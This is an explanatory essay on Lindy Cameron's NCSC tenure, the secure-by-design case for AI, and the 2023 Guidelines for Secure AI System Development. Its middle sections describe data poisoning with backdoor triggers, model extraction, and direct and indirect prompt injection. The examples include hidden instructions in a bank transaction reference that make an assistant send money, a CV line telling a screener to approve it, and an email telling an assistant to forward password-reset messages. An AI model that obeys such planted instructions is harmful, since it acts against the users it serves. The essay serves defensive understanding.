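# Lindy Cameron on AI cyber threats and secure AI system development

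## Cameron's career and her case for building security into AI

Lindy Cameron is a British civil servant who ran the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) from October 2020 to early 2024. ChatGPT came out in the third year of her term. In speeches and interviews during 2023, she argued that companies must make AI systems secure as they build them, because they can't count on adding security later. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and describes itself in its annual review as the country's technical authority for cyber security (NCSC, 2022). It publishes advice, warns of threats and helps organisations respond to serious attacks, but it is not a regulator and cannot fine companies or order them to change their products.

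Cameron (2023), in *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House*, defined artificial intelligence (AI) as the theory and development of computer systems that do work normally requiring human intelligence, such as recognising speech or translating. Most modern AI relies on machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from patterns in the large amount of data developers give it. A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning system trained on a huge body of text, typically from the internet. It answers a prompt by calculating which words are likely to follow. Even an LLM's developers do not fully know what happens inside it, which Cameron called one of the key safety and security challenges.

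### From aid work to cyber security

Cameron's background is in policy and crisis management, not computer science. She comes from Northern Ireland and began her career at the consultancy McKinsey, Trendall (2020) reported in *Former DfID and FCO official Lindy Cameron* when she got the NCSC job. In 1998 she joined the Department for International Development, which then ran British overseas aid. She worked as an adviser in Nigeria, Vietnam and the Balkans, ran the department's offices in Baghdad and Kabul, and in 2009–10 led the British-run reconstruction team in Helmand, in southern Afghanistan. She directed its country programmes from 2016 to 2019, then spent a little over a year as a director general in the Northern Ireland Office.

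She took over the NCSC from Ciaran Martin, its first chief executive. In April 2024 she became British High Commissioner to India, a post equivalent to ambassador. The UK government announced her next appointment on 10 September 2026 in *Lindy Cameron Appointed as New Permanent Under-Secretary, Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*. The Permanent Under-Secretary is the civil servant who runs the Foreign Office and heads the Diplomatic Service. Cameron is the first woman to hold the post in the department's present form.

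Cameron turned to AI after raising other security concerns at the NCSC, and the case she made about it in June 2023 was largely one she already held about technology in general. A year into the job, she named ransomware, malicious software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, as the most immediate cyber threat to British business (Cameron, 2021, *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2021, Chatham House*). In October 2022, some weeks before ChatGPT's release, she said in Singapore that makers should design security into connected devices and smart cities, according to DataGuidance's *UK* (2022). When she opened the NCSC's annual conference in April 2023, she listed AI alongside quantum computing, insecure hardware and software design, and the rise of China, according to Computer Weekly's *CyberUK 23* (2023).

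### The Chatham House argument

Cameron gave the speech at Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, on 14 June 2023, according to the NCSC's *Annual Review 2023* (2023). She started from her own memory of the 1990s, when she was a management consultant and start-ups were appearing everywhere to exploit the internet. "How wrong we were," she said of the trust people placed in it then. Set out in steps, her argument is this:

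1. People expected everyone on the early internet to behave ethically, and gave little thought to security.
2. Hostile states and criminals now exploit weaknesses, some of which have existed since the internet began.
3. When development moves fast, developers often treat security as secondary.
4. AI is developing very fast, much as the internet did in the 1990s.
5. So developers must make security a core requirement of AI now, and must not rely on adding it later.

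The first four steps support the prediction that AI companies will ship insecure systems if nothing changes, but they don't show that those systems would be especially hard to repair afterwards. Cameron added that step in an interview for the BBC's *AI must have better security, says top cyber official*. She said "the scale and complexity of these models" would make it "much more difficult to retrofit security" unless developers applied the right basic principles early.

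This is a claim about degree, as is her line in the speech that "we cannot rely on our ability" to retrofit. Dawood's New Statesman interview with her the same week has a stronger headline, *Lindy Cameron: "You can't retrofit security into AI"*. The interview itself repeats the milder wording from Chatham House, and only the milder claim is supported by an argument.

Cameron told AI developers to predict possible attacks and find ways to reduce them, but she also said that the makers of LLMs do not fully understand their own models. Her speech did not address the tension between these points. If she is right, complexity makes late fixes difficult but also makes early ones incomplete, because developers cannot foresee every attack on a system they do not fully understand. Building security in from the start would then be only a partial remedy, though a team that expects its model to misbehave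 can still limit what the model is able to access.

Cameron then named three priorities for the NCSC. Organisations using AI needed to understand its risks. Attackers might tamper with the data a model learns from, and staff might paste confidential material into a chatbot. Cyber defenders needed to get the most out of AI, which could help them detect attacks sooner and more accurately. The NCSC also had to understand how hostile states and criminals were using AI so that it could disrupt them. She gave the example of an LLM helping foreigners with weak language skills write convincing scam emails.

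None of these priorities directly concerns AI developers, although her main argument is about them. She treated secure development as an overarching need, separate from the list. Five months later, the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development provided joint international advice to developers, which the NCSC presented as an effort to address her warning about retrofitting.

Near the end of the speech, Cameron complained of "huge dystopian hype" about AI, which she thought could make people miss the practical steps needed to secure it. Two weeks earlier, more than 350 researchers and technology executives had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to VOA's *Key US Official Calls for Tech Companies to 'Do Something' About AI*. Cameron did not mention the statement, and she gave no reason to think such fears were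 mistaken. She also offered no evidence that concern about extreme risks had delayed ordinary security work.

She was due to return to the subject on 18 October 2023 as the main speaker at *High-Level Panel* (2023), a Singapore International Cyber Week session on generative AI. The organisers wrote in their summary that generative AI helps defenders make sense of events and makes it easier for attackers to produce exploits, code that takes advantage of a software flaw. These are the organisers' words, but they are close to what Cameron had told Chatham House in June.

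### Secure by design

Cameron called her position "secure by design", meaning that the makers of technology, rather than its users, should be responsible for security from the first stage of development. "I don't want consumers to have to worry," she told the BBC; she wanted producers to think about security instead. Her US counterparts held the same view. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, including the NCSC, had published a joint guide to the principle in April 2023. An expanded version came out two days before the Singapore panel, as Asia News Network's *US cyber security chief calls for international efforts to tackle tech vulnerabilities* (2023) reported.

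The joint text in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview* defines a product as secure by design if its makers build it so that it "reasonably protects" against attackers gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. Secure by default, which is one part of this, means that a product comes with its safest settings already on, at no extra charge.

The agencies gave manufacturers three principles. The first is to take ownership of customers' security outcomes. A company that does so judges itself by how safe its customers are, not by how much it spends on security. When it finds a flaw, it removes that whole class of flaw from its code, whereas many companies patch only the flaw they found and leave similar ones for attackers to find. The second principle is "radical transparency and accountability". Manufacturers should publish complete and accurate records of the vulnerabilities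 in their products, and might share figures on how many customers use strong login protection. The *Joint Guidance* from New Zealand's NCSC gives the third principle as "lead from the top". Executives set a company's priorities, so the agencies wanted them to hold regular meetings on product security and reward the teams that deliver it.

Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, gave some evidence that defaults matter in *Unsafe at Any CPU Speed*, a speech at Carnegie Mellon University in February 2023. She compared companies' figures for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Apple, which had made it the default, reported that 95% of iCloud users had it on. Microsoft's figure was about a quarter of enterprise customers, and Twitter's was below 3% of users. The services and their customers differ, so the default setting cannot account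 for the whole gap, but it very probably accounts for a good deal of it.

The October version of the guide also covers makers of AI models. Lai and Spring had already argued for this in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a post on CISA's blog. They wrote that AI is software, and that an attacker can change a model's output by breaking into the ordinary computer system around it. They called AI the "high interest credit card" of technical debt, which is the repair work that builds up when a team takes shortcuts. Their argument partly addresses the difficulty in Cameron's speech, because developers know how to protect the ordinary parts of a system even if they do not understand the model. But Lai and Spring accepted that some problems peculiar to AI would remain, such as inputs that an attacker has crafted to make a model misclassify them.

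The agencies acknowledged that the approach may raise development costs and that smaller manufacturers may struggle with it. They expected it to save money on maintenance and patching in the long run, but estimated neither the costs nor the savings. They also wrote that existing products can become secure by design "over multiple iterations", which is hard to reconcile with the New Statesman's headline, but not with what Cameron said.

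### Where Easterly went further

Easterly, like Cameron, thought the trouble began when the internet was built without security in mind. In the spring of 2023, about two months before Cameron's speech, she spoke at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The Record's *CISA director* reported that she compared the rush to generative AI with the "original sin of the internet" and said people had to create a multibillion-dollar industry to bolt security on. In November, on the day the Guidelines came out, she said "We can't live in that world with AI" in Reuters' *AI threat demands new approach to security designs* (2023), referring to a world in which manufacturers ship faulty products and expect consumers to patch them.

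They differed over what should make companies comply. At Carnegie Mellon, Easterly asked for legislation to stop technology manufacturers from disclaiming liability in their contracts, and for higher standards of care for software in certain critical infrastructure. She also wanted a "safe harbor", a legal shield for companies that develop and maintain their products securely. Her model was the car industry, where people had blamed accidents on bad drivers for decades until regulation and liability for defective parts moved much of the responsibility to manufacturers. She told the Atlantic Council that the legal and regulatory regimes for using AI safely did not exist, and at the end of May 2023 she urged companies to regulate themselves in the meantime. "Think about what you can do to slow this down," she said, according to VOA.

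At Chatham House, Cameron called for vendors to take more responsibility, but not for new laws or a slowdown. She also spoke warmly of what AI would do for the British economy. She too compared cyber security with cars, telling Dawood in the New Statesman interview that car insurance had encouraged sensible behaviour by charging risky drivers more, and that cyber insurance could do the same for businesses. That incentive falls on the organisation that uses the software, whereas Easterly's falls on the company that made it, which is where secure by design is supposed to put the burden. Cameron did not oppose product rules in general. Dawood also reported that the NCSC was working with a government department to ensure that shops could sell connected devices only if buyers could change the default password.

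Their jobs explain some of the difference. Easterly was a presidential appointee, and the Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy had made it policy to shift liability onto software makers, as Lawfare described. British civil servants do not normally campaign for laws that ministers have not proposed, so Cameron's silence on liability is poor evidence that she opposed it. But Easterly's position deals better with the third step of Cameron's argument. If companies neglect security because they are competing with each other, asking them to be responsible does not reduce that competition.

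Easterly did not get the law she wanted, and in August 2024 she was still calling for a software "liability regime" (Mitchell, 2024, *Easterly pushes for software 'liability regime'*). In October 2025 she wrote in Foreign Affairs that the United States had no enforceable baseline for software security and no penalties for insecure software (reposted by QOSHE as *The End of Cybersecurity*).

### Testing the internet analogy

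Much of Cameron's case rests on the comparison with the internet, but the web's move from HTTP to HTTPS was a very large retrofit that worked. Anyone on the same network can read a web page sent over HTTP, the web's original protocol, while HTTPS encrypts the page. Netscape introduced HTTPS in its browser in 1994, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of HTTPS adoption*. Its early purpose was narrow, and jefftk's *History of HTTPS Usage* quotes a 1995 news report about Netscape software for making credit card purchases safely.

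For about twenty years, most of the web went without HTTPS encryption. A site owner first had to get a certificate, a file that vouches for the site's identity, which could cost hundreds of dollars a year, according to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, considered the complexity of installing certificates a bigger barrier than the price. Researchers from the EFF, the University of Michigan and Mozilla set out to remove both barriers. Their project, Let's Encrypt, began issuing free certificates through an automated system in December 2015 and had issued 100 million by June 2017.

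The effect was large. In *10 Years of Let's Encrypt Certificates*, Josh Aas of Let's Encrypt wrote that the share of connections that were encrypted worldwide rose from below 30% before the project to around 80% about five years later. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) includes Cloudflare data for the third quarter of 2026, when the share was 98.9% of web requests by people and 95.1% of all requests. The two sets of figures do not form one series, because ISRG, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, uses statistics from Firefox users, but both show that encryption had become widespread.

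This retrofit took about 25 years from the tool's invention to its general use, and perhaps five years once somebody had made it free and automatic. In the meantime, certificates cost money and people had less privacy. The EFF recalled that before encryption spread, someone with little technical skill could sit in a café and see much of what people at the next table were doing online.

This history fits Cameron's account only in part. Encryption was available in 1994, close to the beginning of the web, but expense and nuisance, more than naivety, led site owners to leave it out. This strongly supports making systems secure by default, but it is weaker support for the view that security has to come first or not at all. Encryption was also unusually easy to add. It protects the connection without changing the page, so nobody had to rewrite the web.

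Flaws inside software have proved much harder to eliminate. According to Easterly, about two-thirds of known software vulnerabilities are memory-safety errors, in which a program mishandles the computer's memory and gives an attacker a way in. She wrote in her 2025 article that hackers linked to the Chinese state were still exploiting the same types of flaw as the Morris worm, a program that crippled the early internet in 1988. Rewriting decades-old code had been too expensive. Google had more success with Android by changing how it wrote new code. Most of the new code in Android 13 was in languages that prevent such errors, including Rust, and at the time of Easterly's speech Google had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android's Rust code. This approach applies Cameron's advice to an old product by building security into each new part while leaving much of the old code in place.

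Easterly now thinks AI could make it affordable to repair the old code as well. If she is right, the analogy is somewhat weaker for ordinary software, because the high cost of late repairs was a large part of why the internet's early mistakes lasted so long.

AI models have something in common with both cases. A company can put filters, access controls and monitoring around a finished model, much as HTTPS protects a connection without changing the page. But a weakness in what the model has learned is spread across billions of numbers that no engineer can read as code, and Cameron's point about scale and complexity applies most strongly to weaknesses of this kind. AI developers do have the advantage of releasing new models every few months, whereas the internet's basic protocols have lasted for decades. A developer who learns of a flaw therefore soon has a chance to train the next model without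 it, provided that somebody knows how to do so.

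## How AI systems can be attacked, and what the NCSC warned

Adversarial machine learning means attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to systems that learn from data. Academics had studied it for years by the time the NCSC published advice on it in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. An attacker can alter a model's inputs, corrupt its training data, extract secrets from it or, if it is an LLM, slip instructions into its prompt.

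### Altered inputs, poisoned data and extraction

In one test, researchers put stickers on a stop sign and an image-recognition system classified it as a speed limit sign, the BBC reported. A human driver would still have seen a stop sign. The model relies on statistical patterns in the pixels, which only partly match what people look at, so an attacker can search for a small change that alters the classification. The attacker needs some control over the model's input and a way to test changes, for which a similar model is often enough. The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) warn that if a company builds on a publicly available model, attackers can develop an attack on their own copy and use it against the company's version.

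Security teams normally look for places where code behaves in ways its programmers did not intend. Here the code runs correctly, and the fault lies in the rule the model learned from its examples. More testing helps only a little. A model may face billions of possible inputs, and the NCSC considered it almost impossible to verify the model's behaviour on all of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told the BBC in 2023 that industry was just starting to acknowledge real attacks. The first targets seemed to be AI tools that detect intrusions, because hackers want their software to go undetected.

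Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker needs some influence over the training data, which they might get by controlling a web page that a developer later scrapes or by taking a job labelling images. Bad examples can make the model worse in general. They can also plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In an August 2023 NCSC post, *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, Martin R cited research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showing that access to a very small part of the training data can be enough to poison an extremely large model.

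A code review would not reveal that a model had been poisoned. Lorenzo Cavallaro, a computer scientist at University College London, told the BBC that investigators can identify poisoning only in retrospect. The NCSC listed some techniques for finding poisoned examples in its 2022 Principles, but would not confidently recommend them because few people had used them outside universities. It preferred that companies get their data from trusted sources, and advised those that cannot vet their labellers to give each one only part of the dataset. Of all these attacks, poisoning best supports Cameron's argument. Checking data before training is laborious, but finding poisoned examples afterwards is harder, and removing their influence may mean training the model again.

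Extraction requires only the ability to query the model. By sending many queries and studying the answers, an attacker can estimate the model's parameters or build a copy, then use the copy to develop altered inputs in private. Other queries can reveal whether a particular record was in the training data, or recover pieces of that data. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, in a revision that DataGuidance dates to May 2024, after Cameron had left, classifies these as privacy attacks. Requiring a login does little to stop an attacker who is a paying customer and whose individual queries look legitimate. The provider can log queries and look for suspicious patterns. It can also make the answers less detailed, though this makes them less informative for honest users too.

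The NCSC conceded in 2022 that complete security against such attackers would never be possible and that existing defences had significant limitations. It therefore told designers to work out what the rest of the system would do if the model failed, and suggested fixed if-then rules outside the model to contain the damage. Nigel Cannings, founder of the compliance company Intelligent Voice, told Tech Monitor that the NCSC's principles were "vague" and borrowed much from conventional cyber security, though he did not think them wrong. The principles also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. This became a sizeable gap within months because OpenAI used that method in training ChatGPT.

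### The NCSC's posts on ChatGPT and LLMs

In March 2023 the NCSC published *ChatGPT and large language models*, by David C and Paul J (NCSC technical staff publish without full surnames), which dealt mainly with the risk that people would type secrets into ChatGPT. The paper explained that an LLM did not at that time automatically add users' questions to its model, so one person's secret would not simply turn up in another's answer. But the provider stored the questions and would almost certainly use them in development at some point, and its staff or contractors might be able to read them. Hackers could also steal them, or a company with a different approach to privacy could buy the provider. Even a question containing no data could be sensitive if, for example, a chief executive asked how best to lay off an employee.

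The March post advised people to keep sensitive information out of public LLMs and to ask nothing that would cause trouble if it became public. At Chatham House in June, Cameron repeated the concern about confidential material. The March post mentions injection attacks only in a list of LLMs' flaws.

By 30 August, when the NCSC published two more posts, companies were building LLMs into their own products. In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, David C compared this to relying on beta (test) software. He imagined a bank whose customers can ask an LLM assistant about their money. An attacker could steal from a customer without breaking into the bank's computers or learning anyone's password, by sending the customer a transaction request with instructions hidden in the reference text. When the customer asks whether they are spending more this month, the assistant reads the transactions,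 follows the hidden instructions and sends the customer's money to the attacker.

This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text where the system will read it. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the system. Martin R described a researcher who did this to MathGPT, a tool that turned maths questions into code, and obtained a secret key from the computer hosting it. The researcher then disclosed the attack.

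Much of Martin R's post was about more familiar failures. Developers were downloading model files in a format that can run hidden code when opened. In December 2022 somebody uploaded a fake component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, which took sensitive information from the computers of people who installed it. Established precautions, such as checking where a file comes from, could have prevented many of these incidents. They do not prevent prompt injection, and both he and David C wrote that there was no sure defence against it.

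### Why prompt injection is hard to fix

Programmers have long known a similar-looking flaw called SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. An attacker types an SQL command into an ordinary field on a web page, and a badly written program passes it to the database. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the program's command separate from the user's input, so that the database can never execute the input.

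An LLM has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, well after Cameron's term, gives the example of a recruiter who asks an LLM to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the system to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from everything before it. Developers can mark the untrusted text or train the model to prioritise their own instructions. Both methods make an attack less likely to work, but they don't rule it out. Blocking known phrases is even less effective because an attacker can reword the instruction in endless ways.

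David C called the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. David C thought there was a good chance that nobody would ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. In August 2023, eleven weeks after Cameron's speech, he had written that it "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology", so the NCSC had already raised the possibility publicly under Cameron.

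His argument is strong, but the lack of a built-in boundary between instructions and data in LLMs does not prove that training could never produce a reliable one. His own wording allows for that possibility.

### How often it succeeds in 2026

The largest recent test suggests that training has helped a good deal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. The models were working as agents, which use software tools, write code or operate a computer for the user. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, including some against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

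A 0.5% success rate still poses a risk because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 63% after 200 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because repeating a failed attack may achieve nothing, while a skilled attacker learns from failures. Some attack strategies also worked across 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and several families of models.

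Newer figures vary with the test. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, has an average success rate of 19.6% when an LLM judges the results and 15.4% by a simpler automatic check. Its 19 models include some old ones, such as Claude 3 Haiku, so the average is a poor guide to the best current systems. OpenAI reported the same month that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Roughly one indirect attack in 35 still worked, and indirect attacks matter most for an agent that reads other people's emails and web pages. Anthropic wrote in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model to date on an external test of indirect injection.

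Buyers could compare products more easily if developers reported results in the same way. Early in 2026, VentureBeat noted that Anthropic had published success rates for four kinds of agent use, while Google had said only that Gemini 3 improved on earlier models. A recurring contest partly solves this problem. The security company Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and major developers, and held six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Participants try to make agents do irreversible harm, including unintended payments like the one in David C's bank example.

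Developers are automating the search for weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack its other models, partly because the usual robustness tests were no longer challenging enough for its latest ones. However, Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* on research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may be mostly versions of the same one, so the variety of attacks probably matters more than the number.

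Harm has so far been modest compared with the concern. In *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, Coker (2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, still put prompt injection first for LLMs in August 2026 despite few incidents. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an attacker could extract data without the user doing anything. There may be few incidents because the defences are adequate, or because few companies have yet given agents enough power to make hijacking them worthwhile.

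### What is left to build in early

Cameron's argument depends on a contrast between securing a system early and securing it late. Prompt injection weakens that argument because, if an LLM cannot reliably separate instructions from data, developers have no complete fix to apply at either stage. Other attacks leave similar gaps. A later NCSC paper sorts attacks on machine learning into seven classes and describes the dedicated defences as often immature or not widely deployed, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*.

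Secure by design does not require perfect components, because engineers can limit the harm that an unreliable one does. The NCSC repeatedly advised this approach under Cameron. David C told companies in August 2023 to make sure they could accept the worst thing an LLM application was permitted to do, and Martin R suggested a layer of fixed rules to block damaging actions whatever the model's output.

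In December 2025 David C endorsed a more exact rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. In the bank example, the assistant would lose the ability to make payments as soon as it read a stranger's transaction reference. It could still tell the customer whether spending was up this month. The hidden text might make that answer wrong, but it could not make the assistant send money from the account.

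This reply is largely right, but it still supports part of Cameron's point about timing. A bank can add payment powers to an assistant after launch, but removing them would break a service its customers use. Permissions are therefore worth settling early, even though nobody can fix the model.

The limits also make agents less useful. Companies want agents largely because they can read outside material and then act on it, and the rule restricts that combination. The NCSC accepted in 2022 that such controls may limit the benefits of machine learning, and David C later wrote that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use of an LLM. A company will find that hard to accept if its competitors offer a more capable assistant.

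### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) called it the biggest hack in crypto history. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. An initial investigation suggested that the breach might have begun with an engineer's hacked laptop, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance's possible hack triggers $6.3 billion freeze in crypto assets*. Binance then said that the attackers had used a fake job interview and an AI tool to get into its computers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*.

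The AI tool was Binance's own. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that this was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. Constantin reported that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research their targets and deceive them. Both can be true, since hackers may use AI to prepare a fake interview they could have managed without it. If Segal is right, ordinary precautions against impostors and compromised laptops might have stopped the theft before the attackers reached the tool.

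The case supports the advice to limit what an AI system may do, but it is weaker evidence about prompt injection. Someone who controls an employee's computer can often give commands to any tool the employee is logged in to, without using prompt injection. Because those commands would seem to come from the employee, even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would carry them out, and the rule about dropping privileges would not help. A firm limit on what the tool could access, or a second person's approval for sensitive actions, might have helped.

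Binance responded by investing more in AI-enabled detection and starting work on a fund for security research. Detection could expose a hijacked tool sooner, but the damage the tool can do before then still depends on the permissions Binance gives it.

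## What the 2023 Guidelines ask of AI providers, and the limits of voluntary guidance

In November 2023 the advice to limit what an AI system can do became part of a larger international document, the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. The NCSC led the work and developed the text with CISA, and 21 other agencies and ministries signed it. The signatories came from 18 countries, including every member of the G7 as well as Chile, Israel, Nigeria and Singapore, but not China. The *Guidelines* also list 17 organisations that contributed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and research bodies such as RAND and the Alan Turing Institute. Some of the companies that would have to change their practices helped to prepare the advice. This probably made it more practical, though those companies had little reason to ask for strict requirements.

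Cameron called the Guidelines a significant step towards a "truly global, common understanding" of the cyber risks around AI and how to reduce them, according to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*.

### Who is responsible for security

The agencies wrote the 2023 Guidelines for "providers", meaning any person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The guidelines cover all machine learning, but not systems that follow hand-written rules. They are aimed mainly at companies that build products on a model, including those that access another company's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another.

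The agencies noted that it was becoming uncommon for one company to build an entire AI system for others to use, because providers increasingly combine software, data and models from several suppliers. They said the provider of each component should be responsible for the security of users further down the supply chain, because those users usually cannot see enough of the system, or lack the expertise, to judge its risks. "Users" here includes companies that build on someone else's model, so a company can be both a user of an LLM and the provider of a product based on it.

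The Guidelines make an exception for risks that a provider cannot remove. In those cases, the provider is responsible for telling users what risk they are accepting and how to use the component safely. Prompt injection is such a risk. An LLM developer can warn the companies that build on its model, and they can warn their customers, who are least able to do anything about it. The Guidelines therefore let some of the burden of LLMs' most distinctive weakness return to users, although Cameron had wanted to relieve them of it.

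### The four stages

The agencies set out 17 guidelines in four stages.

| Stage | What a provider should do |
|---|---|
| Secure design | Make staff aware of threats; work out how attackers might target the system; design for security as well as performance; weigh security when choosing a model |
| Secure development | Secure the supply chain; track and protect assets; document data, models and prompts; manage technical debt |
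| Secure deployment | Secure the infrastructure; protect the model continuously; prepare for incidents; release AI responsibly; make safe use easy |
| Secure operation and maintenance | Monitor the system's behaviour; monitor its inputs; make updates secure by design; share lessons |

Much of this advice would suit any software company. The parts specific to AI begin with deciding whether AI is the right tool for the task, a step many companies might skip. If it is, the provider should treat a third-party model as untrusted code, scan the file and open it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where hidden code can do little damage.

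The provider should also restrict the actions a model can trigger, such as changing files or sending output to other systems. Riskier capabilities should be off until the user turns them on.

As soon as training ends, the provider should sign the model file or publish a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. A customer who downloads the model can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one to detect tampering. But neither a signature nor a hash can be used to detect problems introduced earlier, such as poisoned training data.

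Before release, the provider should test the system's security, for example by red teaming, in which testers attack it as an adversary would. The agencies declared tests for safety and fairness out of scope, so a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice without being attacked could pass every test they ask for.

After release, the provider should log prompts and other inputs, as far as privacy law allows, so it can investigate attacks. It should also treat a major change to the data, model or prompt as a new version, since any of these can alter how the system behaves. Customers should be able to preview a new model and keep using the old one while they test. Under the same guideline, providers should make automatic updates the default. That is good advice for fixing ordinary bugs, but an automatic change of model could invalidate a customer's earlier tests, and the agencies did not explain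 how to reconcile automatic updates with customer testing.

### An email assistant, stage by stage

Suppose a small company sells an assistant that reads a customer's inbox, summarises the messages and sends replies. The assistant uses another company's LLM through an API. An attacker emails a customer and hides an instruction in the message for the assistant to forward any password-reset emails to an outside address.

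At the design stage, the company should notice that anybody who knows a customer's address can put text in front of the LLM. It could let the assistant write drafts but require the customer's approval to send them, and block forwarding to unfamiliar addresses. This would stop the attack even if the LLM followed the hidden instruction, but an attacker could still mislead the customer. Hidden text might make the assistant describe a fake invoice as routine, and the customer would then pay it. Customers may also get used to approving drafts they have not read.

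During development, the company would check its suppliers and record which model and instructions it uses. These steps could catch a malicious software component, such as the fake part of PyTorch, but would probably miss a backdoor in the LLM. The company cannot inspect the training data, and because it reaches the model through an API, it has no model file whose hash it could check. It therefore has to trust the supplier's documentation.

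Before deployment, testers would send the assistant hostile emails, and the company would fix the weaknesses they found. The testers would miss any attack they didn't think to try. Some attacks succeeded against even the leading models in the public competition, so one small team's failure to find weaknesses is weak evidence that the assistant can resist a determined attacker.

Once the assistant is in use, monitoring might show it drafting messages to the same strange address for dozens of customers. The company could block the address and warn people, though some emails might already have been sent. A single well-aimed attack would be much harder to spot. The monitoring logs would also contain customers' private correspondence, which makes them worth stealing, so the agencies told providers to protect logs as sensitive data.

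Most of the protection in this example comes from requiring approval before the assistant sends an email, which the company decides at the design stage. That supports Cameron's argument about timing. But the agencies asked only for "appropriate restrictions", so a company that wanted a more convenient product could let the assistant send emails freely and decide that a filter was enough.

### How people received the Guidelines

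In *Experts back new global guidelines for AI security*, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the firm's cyber security specialist Stuart Davey called the Guidelines a significant step and welcomed their attention to what happens after development. In TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say*, Joseph Carson of the security company Delinea praised the Guidelines' clear definition of AI. He hoped that more governments would endorse them and that this might eventually lead to regulation.

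Others thought the advice too familiar or too vague. AppleInsider's *New multi-national AI security guidelines are toothless and weak* described the recommendations as common sense without firm action points. Joseph Thacker, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, liked the focus on AI but told TechFinitive that the text was "still pretty vague" about practical actions. Chris Hughes, chief security adviser at Endor Labs and a fellow at CISA, thought the guidelines useful for organisations just starting with AI but not very helpful for those that already had decent security.

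The Guidelines' familiarity is a minor fault, because the agencies deliberately aligned the text with existing guidance on software, and ordinary failures such as unsafe downloads were behind many of the incidents the NCSC had described that summer. Their vagueness is a more serious fault. For example, a provider must carry out "appropriate and effective" security testing before release, but there is no pass mark, so almost any provider could say it had complied.

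The main objection was that compliance was voluntary. Hughes told Dark Reading that the document was only a recommendation and used the word "should" 51 times, he thought. The published text uses it only about a dozen times, and most of the guidelines describe what a good provider does, but he is right that they are not binding. He said in Dark Reading's *CISA, NCSC Offer a Road Map, Not Rules* that security costs money and can slow a product down, and that companies competing on speed and revenue tend not to do what isn't required.

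In May 2024, after Cameron had left, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, made much the same point about the technology market as a whole. He argued that companies knew how to build secure technology but that the market did not reward them for it, according to the NCSC press release *National Cyber Security Centre CTO*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Current Market Forces Disincentivizing Cybersecurity, Says NCSC CTO* quotes him calling the market's focus on value and cost "the enemy of cybersecurity".

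In a June 2025 NCSC blog post, Whitehouse and a colleague went further, writing that customers, insurers, government and wider society ultimately pay for poor security, while the vendors do not, as quoted in The Record's *UK cyber agency pushes for 'strategic policy agenda' as government efforts stall*. This undercuts the Guidelines' commercial argument that investing in security early would prevent costly redesigns later. If other people bear most of the cost of an insecure product, a vendor may find it cheaper to leave it as it is.

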